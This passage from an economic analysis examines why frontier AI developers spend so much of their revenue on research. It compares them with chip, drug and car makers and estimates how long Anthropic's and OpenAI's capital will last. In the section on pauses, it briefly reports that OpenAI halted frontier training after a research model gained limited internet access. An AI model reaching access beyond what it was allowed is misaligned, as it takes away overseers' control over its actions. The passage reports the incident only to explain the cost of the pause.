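Imitation has a less certain effect on research budgets than on prices. It can raise spending by making a leader replace its models sooner, or lower spending by shrinking the reward for leading, as in the earlier example where the leader's profit fell to $5 billion. Followers should be able to spend less for the same result, although it is unclear from Denain and Wu's figures on training shares whether they do. On the evidence so far, the pressure to replace models sooner has been the stronger effect at the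 frontier. OpenAI increased its computing spending in the same months that it cut prices.

### What would weaken the race

If one of the leading developers failed, the others would gain its customers, and their research intensity would fall at first because their revenue would rise. The longer-term effect would depend on whether new companies could enter. In Sutton's model, four companies spend a larger share of revenue on research than five do, because their margins are higher and they have to use those margins to stay ahead of possible entrants. A single company safe from entry would have less reason to spend, since a better AI model would mostly replace profits it was already earning.

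The historical evidence on this is thin. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a study that found substantially more innovation after the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. They also cite a study of American cartels, which found that companies innovated more while the cartels were operating, apparently because higher profits made research easier to finance. That explanation could apply to AI companies that have trouble raising money.

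A model would have a longer commercial life if customers rarely switched. Switching is easy now partly because a model doesn't learn much from working for a particular customer. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from the work it does, could change that. A law firm whose assistant had spent two years learning its files would hesitate to start again with another company, even if the rival's model were somewhat better. Companies might then spend more on research at first, to sign up customers before switching became hard, and less afterward.

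Developers could also specialise, as Anthropic has done to some extent with programming. If customers for different kinds of work didn't overlap, one of Sutton's conditions would fail, and a company that released a much better model would take fewer customers from the rest. General models make it hard to keep these customers separate, because OpenAI can use most of the same research to serve programmers.

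Developers or governments could limit the race to build more capable models. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing the most advanced development together, and Altman supported the idea. Within days, their companies released cheaper versions of existing models. Nolan notes that these were not a major step up in capability, so they were compatible with the proposal. Competition on price and efficiency would presumably continue under any similar agreement, but a common limit would remove much of the research that companies do only to keep up with one another. Existing models would stay competitive for longer, and revenue could keep growing as more customers adopted them.

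### Models that earn nothing

A company that pauses alone gets none of those benefits. OpenAI paused alone twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*.

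A short pause saves little because the company has already committed to paying for its chips and staff. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or roughly $1.5 billion over eleven days. If a fifth of that had been for the paused work and the chips had stood idle, the pause would have wasted about $300 million. OpenAI hasn't published the real share, and it can use the chips for other work, as it did in August when it restricted work on its Astra models.

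Delaying a model's release can reduce revenue as well as leave chips idle. If rivals will overtake the model on a fixed date, each month of delay leaves it one month less to earn a premium. On GPT-5's figures, losing one month of four would have reduced revenue from $6 billion to $4.5 billion and raised the preceding research spending from 83% of revenue to 111%. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release, so some delay is likely to be permanent.

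Some models may never go on sale. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. It described those models as far more powerful than the public ones and said staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

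A withheld model costs as much to develop as a released one but brings in no direct revenue. Researchers can still use it to write code, run experiments or produce training data for smaller models that the company does sell. This use also counts as research spending, so relying heavily on an unreleased model raises a company's R&D spending while its revenue has to come from weaker products.

How much revenue a company loses by holding back its best model depends on what its rivals do. If Anthropic alone held back its best model, customers could leave for OpenAI's. If both companies did, their public models would face less competition and could earn money for longer, at least until an open-weight developer caught up.

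## Research spending in other industries

Older research-heavy industries spend a much smaller share of revenue on research than frontier AI companies. In the United States in 2023, semiconductor companies spent 25.8% of sales on research, drug makers 17.8% and software publishers 14.6%. These figures come from *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, by the US National Science Foundation's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. OpenAI spent 147% of its revenue on research in 2025, and Anthropic spent an estimated 50% to 60% in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic are simply young technology companies, their ratios should eventually fall toward those of the older industries.

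### Current ratios by industry

| US industry | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 20% | 25.8% |
| Scientific research and development services | 41% | 21.5% |
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 16% | 17.8% |
| Software publishers | 13% | 14.6% |
| Computer systems design | | 11.8% |
| All industries | | 5.1% |

The 2021 figures come from an earlier NCSES report. Part of the rise in semiconductors reflects weak chip sales in 2023. ITIF's *Tracking R&D Leadership* (2026), from a US think tank, puts American semiconductor companies' research at nearly 20% of revenue. The definitions may also differ. NCSES counts only research done in the United States, but includes research that a customer or the government paid for. This outside funding covered about 12% of US business research in 2023.

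The table has no separate row for biotechnology. A large biotechnology company can spend about the same share of its revenue on research as other drug makers. Amgen, for example, spent about 18% in 2024, according to its annual report. Very small biotechnology companies spend a share closer to that of an AI developer. Biotechnology research companies with fewer than ten employees spent 94% of their sales on research in 2023, according to NCSES's *Domestic sales and domestic R&D performed by the company*.

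Car makers have much lower ratios. *The 2024 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (Nindl, Napolitano and colleagues, 2024) lists Volkswagen's research spending in 2023 as €22 billion, the most of any company based in the European Union. That was about 7% of the €322 billion revenue in Volkswagen's annual report. General Motors spent about 5% of its revenue on research in 2024.

An industry that spends a small share of its revenue on research can still spend a large amount in total. The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* covers the 2,000 companies that spent the most on research in 2024, which together spent €1,446 billion. Car companies accounted for 13.6% of that, compared with 24.9% for software, 22.0% for computing and communications hardware, and 19.9% for health.

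### How statisticians build the averages

NCSES adds up the research spending of every company in an industry and divides it by their combined sales, so companies with large sales largely determine the result. Suppose an industry consists of one drug company with $50 billion in sales and $9 billion in research spending, and twenty start-ups that each spend $50 million on research and sell nothing. The industry's ratio is 20%, close to the large company's 18%.

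The average for a given year includes only companies that still exist, so it leaves out what closed companies spent in earlier years. NCSES sampled 46,000 companies for 2023, but about 3,500 turned out to be outside the survey's scope. Some had merged, shrunk below ten employees or gone out of business.

That omission can be large. For example, ten companies might each spend $100 million a year on research for five years and earn nothing. Nine then close, and the tenth earns $1 billion a year for ten years, spending $200 million of it on research each year. Its ratio of research to revenue is 20% in each of those ten years and 25% over all fifteen. For the ten companies together, research comes to $7 billion against $10 billion of revenue, or 70%. An investor who backed all ten from the start would bear research spending equal to 70% of revenue, but industry statistics for the later years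 would show only 20%.

The European Scoreboard is even more selective. A company had to spend at least €67 million on research to enter the ranking for 2023, and Nindl and colleagues took their figures from published accounts. OpenAI spent more than a hundred times that amount in 2024 but published no accounts. The top 50 companies accounted for 40% of the ranking's research spending in 2023.

Wages affect comparisons between countries. ITIF estimates that the same research budget pays for 2.3 times as many workers at a Chinese company as at an American one, so a Chinese car maker can do as much research while spending a smaller share of its revenue. Adjusting for wages would make less difference for MiniMax, which spent about three times as much on research compute as on staff.

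### Differences between the industries

The next table roughly summarizes five features that affect how profitable research is. The entries describe typical products, and every row has exceptions.

| Industry | Legal protection | How long a product leads | Cost of serving one more customer | Computing as a share of research | Time to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Patents, 20 years from filing | Often ten years or more | Low | Small | Years |
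| AI chips | Patents | One or two years | Moderate | Modest | Years |
| Chip manufacturing | Patents and trade secrets | Two or three years | High if it needs a new factory | Modest | Years |
| Software | Mostly copyright | Years, with updates | Very low | Small | Months to years |
| Cars | Patents and design rights | Five to eight years | High | Small | Years |
| Frontier AI | Trade secrets and some copyright | Months | Moderate | Often more than half | Months |

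Software is the industry most similar to frontier AI in how products reach customers. The drug industry differs most in how long an advance stays exclusive, because a drug company can charge a high price until its patent expires, even if competitors know the formula. An AI developer has no comparable protection once competitors work out its methods.

AI companies spend a much larger share of their research budgets on computing than companies in the other industries do. A company can buy computing faster than it can hire experienced staff, so an AI developer can expand or cut its research more quickly than a drug or car company can, unless it has signed long contracts.

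### Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use. Its research spending rose by 76% in two years but fell by almost two-thirds as a share of revenue. These figures come from its annual reports, which cover fiscal years ending in January.

| Fiscal year | Revenue ($ billion) | Research ($ billion) | Research intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.9 | 5.3 | 20% |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 7.3 | 27% |
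| 2024 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 14% |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 12.9 | 10% |

The starting year exaggerates the fall somewhat. In fiscal 2023, sales of graphics cards for games slumped while Nvidia kept hiring engineers, which pushed the ratio up from 20%. Measured from fiscal 2022, the ratio halved.

Nvidia could have spent far more on research in fiscal 2025. After the costs of making its chips, sales and administration, it had $94 billion left, or about 72% of its revenue. It spent $12.9 billion of that on research and kept the rest as operating profit. A company with a high self-funding level therefore won't necessarily spend up to it. Nvidia's revenue had grown nearly fivefold in two years, while its workforce had grown by less than 40%, from about 26,000 to 36,000. Chip design needs experienced engineers, and a company can't usefully hire five times as many of them in two years.

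In 2026, Anthropic's revenue also grew much faster than the company could expand its research. But Anthropic can turn extra revenue into research by renting more chips, once capacity is available, so it has less reason to limit research spending to 10% of revenue.

Nvidia is also better protected from imitators than frontier AI developers are. Its customers have spent years writing software for its chips with tools it has offered since 2007, and moving that software to another company's chips takes far more work than switching between AI models. But like frontier developers, Nvidia replaces its products often, releasing a new generation of AI chips every year or two.

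Chip prices also connect the two industries' ratios. Nvidia's operating profit was about 62 cents per dollar of revenue in fiscal 2025. When an AI company rents Nvidia chips for experiments, it records the rent as research spending, and that rent has to cover Nvidia's profit. Cheaper chips would lower AI companies' research spending as a share of revenue if they bought the same amount of computing, but they might buy more.

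### Moderna

Moderna, an American biotechnology company, had no product on the market before its COVID-19 vaccine. Its research and development spending as a share of revenue fell in a single year from a level typical of a start-up to one typical of a mature drug maker, then rose back to start-up levels.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Research ($ billion) | Research intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
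| 2019 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 827% |
| 2020 | 0.80 | 1.37 | 171% |
| 2021 | 18.47 | 1.99 | 11% |
| 2022 | 19.26 | 3.30 | 17% |
| 2023 | 6.85 | 4.85 | 71% |
| 2024 | 3.24 | 4.54 | 140% |

About two-thirds of the 2020 revenue came from grants, mostly from the US government to develop the vaccine. Excluding those grants, research spending was about 500% of revenue that year.

In 2021, Moderna's research spending as a share of revenue was below the drug industry average. Nearly all of that revenue came from its COVID-19 vaccine, and sales fell by 64% in 2023 as fewer people wanted booster doses. Research spending rose by 47% that year. Moderna had used its vaccine profits to start trials of other products, and such trials may run for several years.

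Falling sales also left Moderna less able to pay for research. The cost of making and delivering the vaccine rose from about 15% of product sales in 2021 to about 70% in 2023, because Moderna wrote off vaccine it couldn't sell and paid for manufacturing capacity it no longer needed. Its self-funding level fell from 83% of revenue to 9%. Moderna covered most of the gap from savings, and its cash and investments fell from $18.2 billion at the end of 2022 to $9.5 billion at the end of 2024. In September 2024, it announced plans to cut about $1.1 billion from its yearly research spending by 2027.

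An AI company that ordered computing capacity for growth that didn't come would face much the same squeeze. Like Moderna, it would have to pay for unused capacity and would have research budgets set when prospects were better. But it could probably cut experiments within weeks, while stopping a drug trial halfway wastes much of the money already spent on it. The chips would also remain useful for other work, whereas Moderna's unsold vaccine had an expiry date.

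A fall in an AI developer's sales would probably also have different causes from Moderna's. Patents and the need for human trials protect a vaccine from quick copying, and Moderna's sales fell mainly because demand for the whole product category shrank. Demand for AI is still growing fast, but one developer can lose its customers to another within months. Moderna also spent its research money mostly on trials and staff, and little on computing.

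### Intel and the cost of factories

Intel designs processors and makes most of them in its own factories. Its annual reports show that its research and development spending as a share of revenue nearly doubled in four years, mainly because revenue fell.

| Year | Revenue ($ billion) | Research ($ billion) | Research intensity | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Capital expenditure over revenue |
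|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 77.9 | 13.6 | 17% | 14.3 | 18% |
| 2022 | 63.1 | 17.5 | 28% | 24.8 | 39% |
| 2024 | 53.1 | 16.5 | 31% | 23.9 | 45% |

Intel's research spending grew by 22% over the period while its revenue shrank by 32%. The company had fallen behind the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in making the smallest, fastest circuits and was losing customers to companies whose chips TSMC produced, so it kept spending on research to catch up. Its high ratio of research spending to revenue therefore reflected trouble as well as ambition.

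Chipmakers' reported research spending excludes the cost of factories, except for depreciation on equipment that researchers use. But a new manufacturing process earns nothing until a company builds a factory that can use it. In 2024, TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, spent about 7% of its revenue on research and another 33% on capital expenditure. Research intensity alone, which is no higher at TSMC than at Volkswagen, therefore understates how much TSMC invests in new technology.

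Leaving capital purchases out of research spending makes little difference for most industries. American companies spent $38 billion on buildings and equipment for research in 2023, according to NCSES. Its research total already included about $27 billion of depreciation on such assets, and replacing that depreciation with the year's purchases would have raised the total by less than 2%.

The treatment of equipment costs matters especially in comparisons with AI companies. Most frontier developers rent their computing, and the rent covers the owner's chips, buildings and profit. When researchers use the rented capacity, the full rent counts as research spending. A renting developer's ratio of research spending to revenue therefore includes the cost of equipment, while Intel's leaves most of it out. AI companies can also move chips between research and serving customers, but Intel can't use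 an idle production line to design a processor.

A stricter comparison excludes computing from the AI companies' research spending. At OpenAI, research spending other than payments to Microsoft was 66% of revenue in 2025, still far above any of the industry averages. At Anthropic, estimates for the first half of 2026 leave about 10% to 20% of revenue for research costs other than computing, which is in line with American software publishers.

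Intel's chips are harder to copy than AI models, because even a competitor that knows roughly how Intel makes them would need a new factory, which costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build and tune. Intel lost its lead despite this protection. A company whose products are hard to copy may still have to raise research spending as its revenue falls.

### Whether AI will settle between 10% and 30%

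Most large technology companies spend between a tenth and a third of their revenue on research, including Alphabet at 14% and Meta at 27% in 2024. The argument from mature industries combines this fact with two assumptions. The first is that frontier AI companies will also mature, meaning that their growth will slow to ordinary rates and they will stop relying on investors. The second is that research will then be about as profitable for them as it is for software or drug companies.

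A company that stops relying on investors has to bring its research and development spending, as a share of revenue, down to a level it can fund itself. That level can be higher than 30%. Anthropic's self-funding level was roughly 46% to 55% in the first half of 2026.

Comparisons with other industries are weaker than they look, because people choose the comparison group partly by its research spending. ITIF analyses nine "advanced" sectors, and an industry usually gets that label because it does a lot of research. Across all American companies that do or fund research, research spending is 5.1% of revenue. Apple, a technology giant, spent 8% in its 2024 fiscal year. Some profitable companies spend a much larger share. Cadence, which sells software for designing chips, spent 33% of its revenue on research in 2024 and had an operating margin of about 29%. The drug maker Regeneron spent 36%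 and made a net profit of $4.4 billion.

Cadence may be a better comparison for frontier AI companies than the software industry average. It has few serious rivals, spends little to serve each additional customer, and has to update its chip-design software for every new generation of chips. However, its customers are slower to switch than AI users because engineers build years of work around its tools.

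The averages also include only companies that survived, so at best they predict what an AI company will spend if it succeeds, not whether OpenAI or Anthropic will succeed. If one of them failed, its ratio would disappear from later statistics instead of settling at 20%, like the ratios of the nine failed companies in the earlier example. The benchmark for mature companies is also less independent of AI than it was, because the ratios for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft now include their own AI research.

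Individual companies' R&D spending does not reliably settle at a stable share of revenue. Over four years or less, that share ranged from 10% to 27% at Nvidia, from 17% to 31% at Intel and from 11% to 140% at Moderna. Sector averages are steadier because one company's bad year offsets another's good one. This effect would be much weaker in a market with two or three large AI developers.

The steady-state formula for a mature company's best research budget shows roughly how wide the possible range is. The next table assumes 10% annual growth, a 15% discount rate and a 60% obsolescence rate, so research loses most of its value within a year.

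| Illustrative case | Margin on extra sales | Responsiveness of revenue to research | Best research intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price war, satisfied customers | 25% | 0.3 | 7% |
| Similar to software | 50% | 0.4 | 19% |
| Better models still win much more revenue | 55% | 0.8 | 41% |

With a margin of 50%, the result falls between 10% and 30% as long as responsiveness is between about 0.21 and 0.64. The breadth of that range is a reason to take the argument seriously as a rough guess, but nobody has yet measured responsiveness for AI.

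The short life of AI models raises the ratio only modestly. If the obsolescence rate were 10%, as it might be for a drug company, the software-like case would give 16% instead of 19%. Research that becomes obsolete quickly needs frequent replacement, but it is also a worse investment, and the two effects largely cancel out. Short product lives would keep the ratio high mainly by making customers leave quickly when a company falls behind, which would show up as higher responsiveness.

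AI companies' research spending could fall below 10% of revenue if their models became hard to tell apart. Prices would then fall toward the cost of computing, as they have for open-weight models, leaving little for research. At the car maker Volkswagen, for example, cost of sales takes about 80% of revenue, which leaves too little to spend 30% on research. The ratio would also fall, as Nvidia's did, if a developer added large revenues from advertising or from reselling computing capacity without much extra research.

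Keeping research spending above 30% of revenue would require strong margins and research that keeps winning customers. This is more plausible for AI than for most industries, because an AI developer can keep buying computing power long after a chip designer would run short of engineers to hire or a drug company would run short of promising compounds to test.

On current estimates, whether Anthropic falls within or above the range depends almost entirely on its spending on research compute. If its other research costs stay at 10% to 20% of revenue, research compute has to fall from about 40% of revenue to between 10% and 20% to bring the total down to 30%.

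## Outside capital and how long it can last

OpenAI can spend a much larger share of its revenue on research than a software or drug company because investors pay the difference. How long that can continue varies greatly between companies. Anthropic raised about $118 billion in November 2026 and could pay for the computing it has ordered through 2030 even if its revenue levelled off within a year. OpenAI spends its cash much faster. On its own forecasts, it will need more money by about mid-2028. If its revenue fell, it could need more before the end of 2027.

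### Who pays when revenue can't

A company that spends more on research than its own business can fund can sell shares, borrow, or take money from its suppliers. A laboratory inside a larger company can also draw on its parent's profits.

Shareholders can't demand their money back, so a completed share sale is the most secure funding a company can get. But they can skip the next sale or insist on a lower price. Companies also announce some money well before it arrives. When OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, it received $10 billion at once, and $20 billion of the rest depended on a corporate restructuring, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*.

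A company has to repay a convertible note that doesn't turn into shares. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older notes, because converting them would have taken its stake above an agreed limit of 12%. When the notes fall due, Amazon can ask for cash or subtract the debt from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements, and either would leave Anthropic with less cash.

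Ordinary lenders want interest and repayment, and they can refuse to refinance a loan. According to the Financial Times (cited by Dina), borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

Suppliers have an extra reason to invest in an AI developer, because it spends much of the money on their products. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under another signed in April. Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more from Google until the end of 2030, and up to $15 billion more from Amazon in $5 billion portions as it reaches milestones for computing capacity. But Google can defer some of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which is when Anthropic would need it most. Google's $20 billion may also have shrunk by up to half, because the agreement reduces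 it if Google buys shares alongside the public offering.

Data-center owners provide a less visible kind of finance. Anthropic buys little equipment itself, but by the end of June 2026 it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that other companies own the leased capacity and can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. If those companies' lenders lose confidence, the capacity may arrive late or never, even if Anthropic has plenty of cash.

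Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs depend on their parents' advertising profits. A parent's managers can cut a laboratory's budget at any time without persuading outside investors. Parents can also run short of money. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, earned $5.03 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue, from one unnamed customer in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic, a rival laboratory. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Anthropic spent almost the same amount on short-term computing that quarter. If the two figures describe the same deal, SpaceX supplied all of the expensive capacity that pushed Anthropic into an operating loss.

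### Anthropic's cash after its share sale

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit it could draw on. The credit, $14.8 billion of that total, is best left out of a funding calculation because Anthropic would have to repay it. Anthropic raised more money by selling shares in November.

| Money available to Anthropic | $ billion |
|---|---|
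| Cash | 95.6 |
| Short-term investments | 36.3 |
| Public share sale, Anthropic's part | 91.6 |
| Private share sale to seven companies | 26.0 |
| Total | 249.5 |

Early reports put Anthropic's public share sale at $81.3 billion, from 980 million shares at $83 each. About $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and $2.0 billion to existing shareholders who sold shares. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic, worth $12.2 billion. Anthropic (2026) put the final total at $93.5 billion, before the banks' fees, in its closing announcement.

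The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC. All make chips or sell computing, so they gain when Anthropic expands. Their $26 billion would cover about four and a half months of the payments Anthropic has promised over the next year.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had raised $141 billion before the November sale and still had $131 billion of it. Because the company isn't currently burning cash, how long its funding lasts depends on whether revenue keeps up with the contracts it has already signed.

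### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $895.4 billion in the November 2 filing. The company expects $69.8 billion of the payments to fall due by September 2027 and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Smaller figures in the press, such as the one in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), predate the filing that gave the full total.

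Subtracting the first year from the amount due by 2030 leaves $377.7 billion over 13 quarters, or about $29 billion a quarter.

The largest contracts differ a good deal in how easily Anthropic could leave them.

| Contract | Amount ($ billion) | Runs until | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | May 2033 | Serious breach by Microsoft, or capacity it never delivers |
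| Google cloud | about 121.3 | July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | 110.0 | April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Lambda, part of the contract | 34.9 | | Ends if Lambda can't lease its facility |

Anthropic's contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon set minimum payments that it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, with some exceptions. A fall in customer demand wouldn't end these obligations, so the three contracts could keep Anthropic's spending high for seven to ten years after revenue fell short of expectations.

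The SpaceXAI contracts are far more flexible. The original deal was for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic has since ordered more capacity, and the two current agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic could leave both by the end of May and save about $37 billion a year. SpaceX has the same right, so it could take the chips away while Anthropic still needed them.

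Anthropic classes $213.8 billion of its commitments as conditional or open to termination. Some depend on a supplier raising money, finding a site or obtaining permits. Only $4.3 billion of that amount falls due by September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Nearly all of what Anthropic has committed to pay over the next year is firm.

Anthropic could try to resell computing capacity it can't use, if its contracts allow that. The price would depend on how many other companies were also selling. AI chips became more expensive to rent during most of 2026, but The Information reported around the beginning of December that unsold servers and falling rental rates were testing demand for Nvidia's products. If Anthropic resold $10 billion of yearly capacity at 60% of what it paid, it would still lose $4 billion a year. A general fall in demand for AI would lower resale prices and Anthropic's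 own revenue at the same time.

Anthropic can also move computing capacity from research to customers, but that helps only when customers are waiting for it, as they were in the spring of 2026.

### Three paths for Anthropic's revenue

The next table estimates how long Anthropic's $249.5 billion would last if it raised no more money. The calculation for each year is:

cash flow = revenue − compute commitments − sales and partner payments − other cash costs

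Sales, marketing and partner payments take 20% of revenue, about the same as in the first half of 2026. Staff and other cash costs take $5 billion a year. Compute costs $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027 and $116 billion a year after that, with the amount due by 2030 spread evenly.

The first two paths use revenue projections from Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic kept growing at its third-quarter pace of 47% a quarter, it would take in $193.6 billion over the following four quarters. If its growth rate instead kept falling as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters, it would take in $81.7 billion, and revenue would level off at about $21 billion a quarter. After the first year, both paths hold revenue at that year's final-quarter level. On the third path, revenue falls by 10% every quarter.

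| Illustrative result | Growth continues | Growth fades | Revenue falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, year to September 2027 | $194 billion | $82 billion | $52 billion |
| Cash flow in that year | +$80 billion | −$9 billion | −$33 billion |
| Cash flow in the following year | +$130 billion | −$54 billion | −$94 billion |
| Compute over revenue in the following year | 37% | 139% | 338% |
| Money lasts until | Beyond 2030 | Beyond 2030 | December 2029 |

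If growth fades and revenue stops rising, Anthropic would still have about $64 billion at the end of 2030, most of it raised before the slowdown. If growth continues, Anthropic would certainly order more computing than it has already ordered, so its surplus would be much smaller than the table shows.

The fourth row, in which growth fades, is the most relevant to research spending. Compute rises from 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to 139%, close to its share in late 2025. Serving a steady number of customers wouldn't take much more computing than today, so Anthropic would have to use most of the new capacity for research, resell it or leave it idle. Research intensity could therefore rise steeply at a company that had stopped growing, even if it never decided to do more research.

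Assuming even payments from late 2027 probably puts the date the money runs out too early, because the contracts grow over time. If half of the conditional contracts fall due before 2031 and Anthropic doesn't have to make any of those payments, its money lasts almost a year longer on the falling path.

Anthropic would need about $152 billion of revenue a year, or 2.2 times its third-quarter rate, to meet its commitments from 2028 to 2030 without using savings. Sacra estimates that it had reached an annualised $80 billion by the end of October. Its revenue more than tripled in the first three quarters of 2026, so doubling again within a year or two is plausible. But Anthropic has little contracted revenue. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's sales, and Kahn reports that many of them can cut their use or leave with little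 or no notice.

### OpenAI's shorter horizon

OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025, according to 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Its largest source of money is a $122 billion funding round from earlier in 2026, which valued it at $852 billion. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) lists SoftBank and Nvidia among more than two dozen investors.

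OpenAI hasn't published a current cash balance, so how long its money will last can only be estimated. If it has received all of the $122 billion, subtracting the 2026 burn would leave $77 billion at the start of 2027, plus whatever cash it had before the round. Subtracting the burn forecast for 2027 would leave $37 billion.

In July, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the latest figures for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, an average of $64 billion a year. At that rate, the remaining $37 billion would last about seven months, until July 2028. OpenAI expects to stop burning cash in 2030, so it will probably burn more in 2028 and 2029 than in 2030, and the money could run out a couple of months earlier.

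Lower revenue considerably shortens how long the capital lasts. The next table assumes that for every dollar of revenue OpenAI misses in 2027, it saves only 30 cents, 20 from lower payments to Microsoft and 10 from computing it can avoid buying. On the two weaker paths, the yearly burn stays at its 2027 level in later years. The last column shows the effect if $30 billion of the funding round never arrived.

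| Illustrative revenue in 2027 | Cash burn in 2027 | Months of money from January 2027 | Months with $30 billion less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples to $105 billion, as forecast | $40 billion | 19 | 13 |
| Doubles to $70 billion | $65 billion | 14 | 9 |
| Falls by 10% to $32 billion | $91 billion | 10 | 6 |

Every extra $10 billion of older savings would let OpenAI last one to two months longer. OpenAI could also last longer by cutting experiments, but only as far as it can get out of its computing contracts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its commitments at $750 billion through 2030. As of July, OpenAI planned to spend a similar amount, $856 billion, so the $750 billion figure may mix binding contracts with plans.

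OpenAI is trying to raise another $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It has already reduced the size of the round and given investors more time, according to Dina. The money would cover less than four months of cash burn at the average rate forecast for 2028 to 2030. A public share sale that raised as much as Anthropic's would cover almost a year and a half, but OpenAI has put its sale off until 2027. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves.

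The lower a company's valuation, the larger the stake it must sell to cover each year of losses. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI could cover a $64 billion cash burn by selling about 5% of the company. At $400 billion it would have to sell 16%, and after three such years the original owners would hold less than 60%. A falling share price can make the same research budget unaffordable even if the business hasn't changed.

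### The market for AI shares and debt

The big technology companies, which supply much of the computing and some of the capital, have stretched their finances. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) adds that construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they invest more cash than their operations bring in. Both companies are still very profitable, but they now have less spare cash to rescue a laboratory or a partner.

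In late November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Its Financial Stability Report described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Google's dealings with Anthropic are an example of circular financing, since Google invests in the company, sells to it and buys from it. If Anthropic's sales fell, Google could lose money on both its Anthropic shares and its cloud business.

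Before Anthropic's listing, it was unclear whether investors would pay the price it wanted. Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026), published on November 6, described the sharpest fall in technology shares in a year. Some investors doubted that the sale could go ahead that month and wanted a valuation below $1.5 trillion. They cited Anthropic's history of quarterly losses and its large commitments.

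The sale went better than they expected. Four days later, Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and it sold many more than that at $83. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed above $97 on their first day, while the main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows. By early December, though, the company was worth about $1.4 trillion, down from $1.5 trillion at its listing.

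Investors evidently still had plenty of money for AI in November, but they were choosing between companies. Altman said in the week of Anthropic's listing that demand for AI shares far outstripped supply. Two weeks later, OpenAI still hadn't closed its $20 billion round. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations shouldn't be within 20% of each other.

### How two earlier booms ended

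The American telecoms boom began after a 1996 law opened local telephone markets to competition. Over the next five years, companies spent more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, on fiber-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. Internet traffic roughly doubled every year in the late 1990s, but many companies had built for much faster growth. New equipment also let each strand of fiber carry far more data, which added to the glut. Prices collapsed, and companies that had counted on high prices couldn't pay interest on their bonds.

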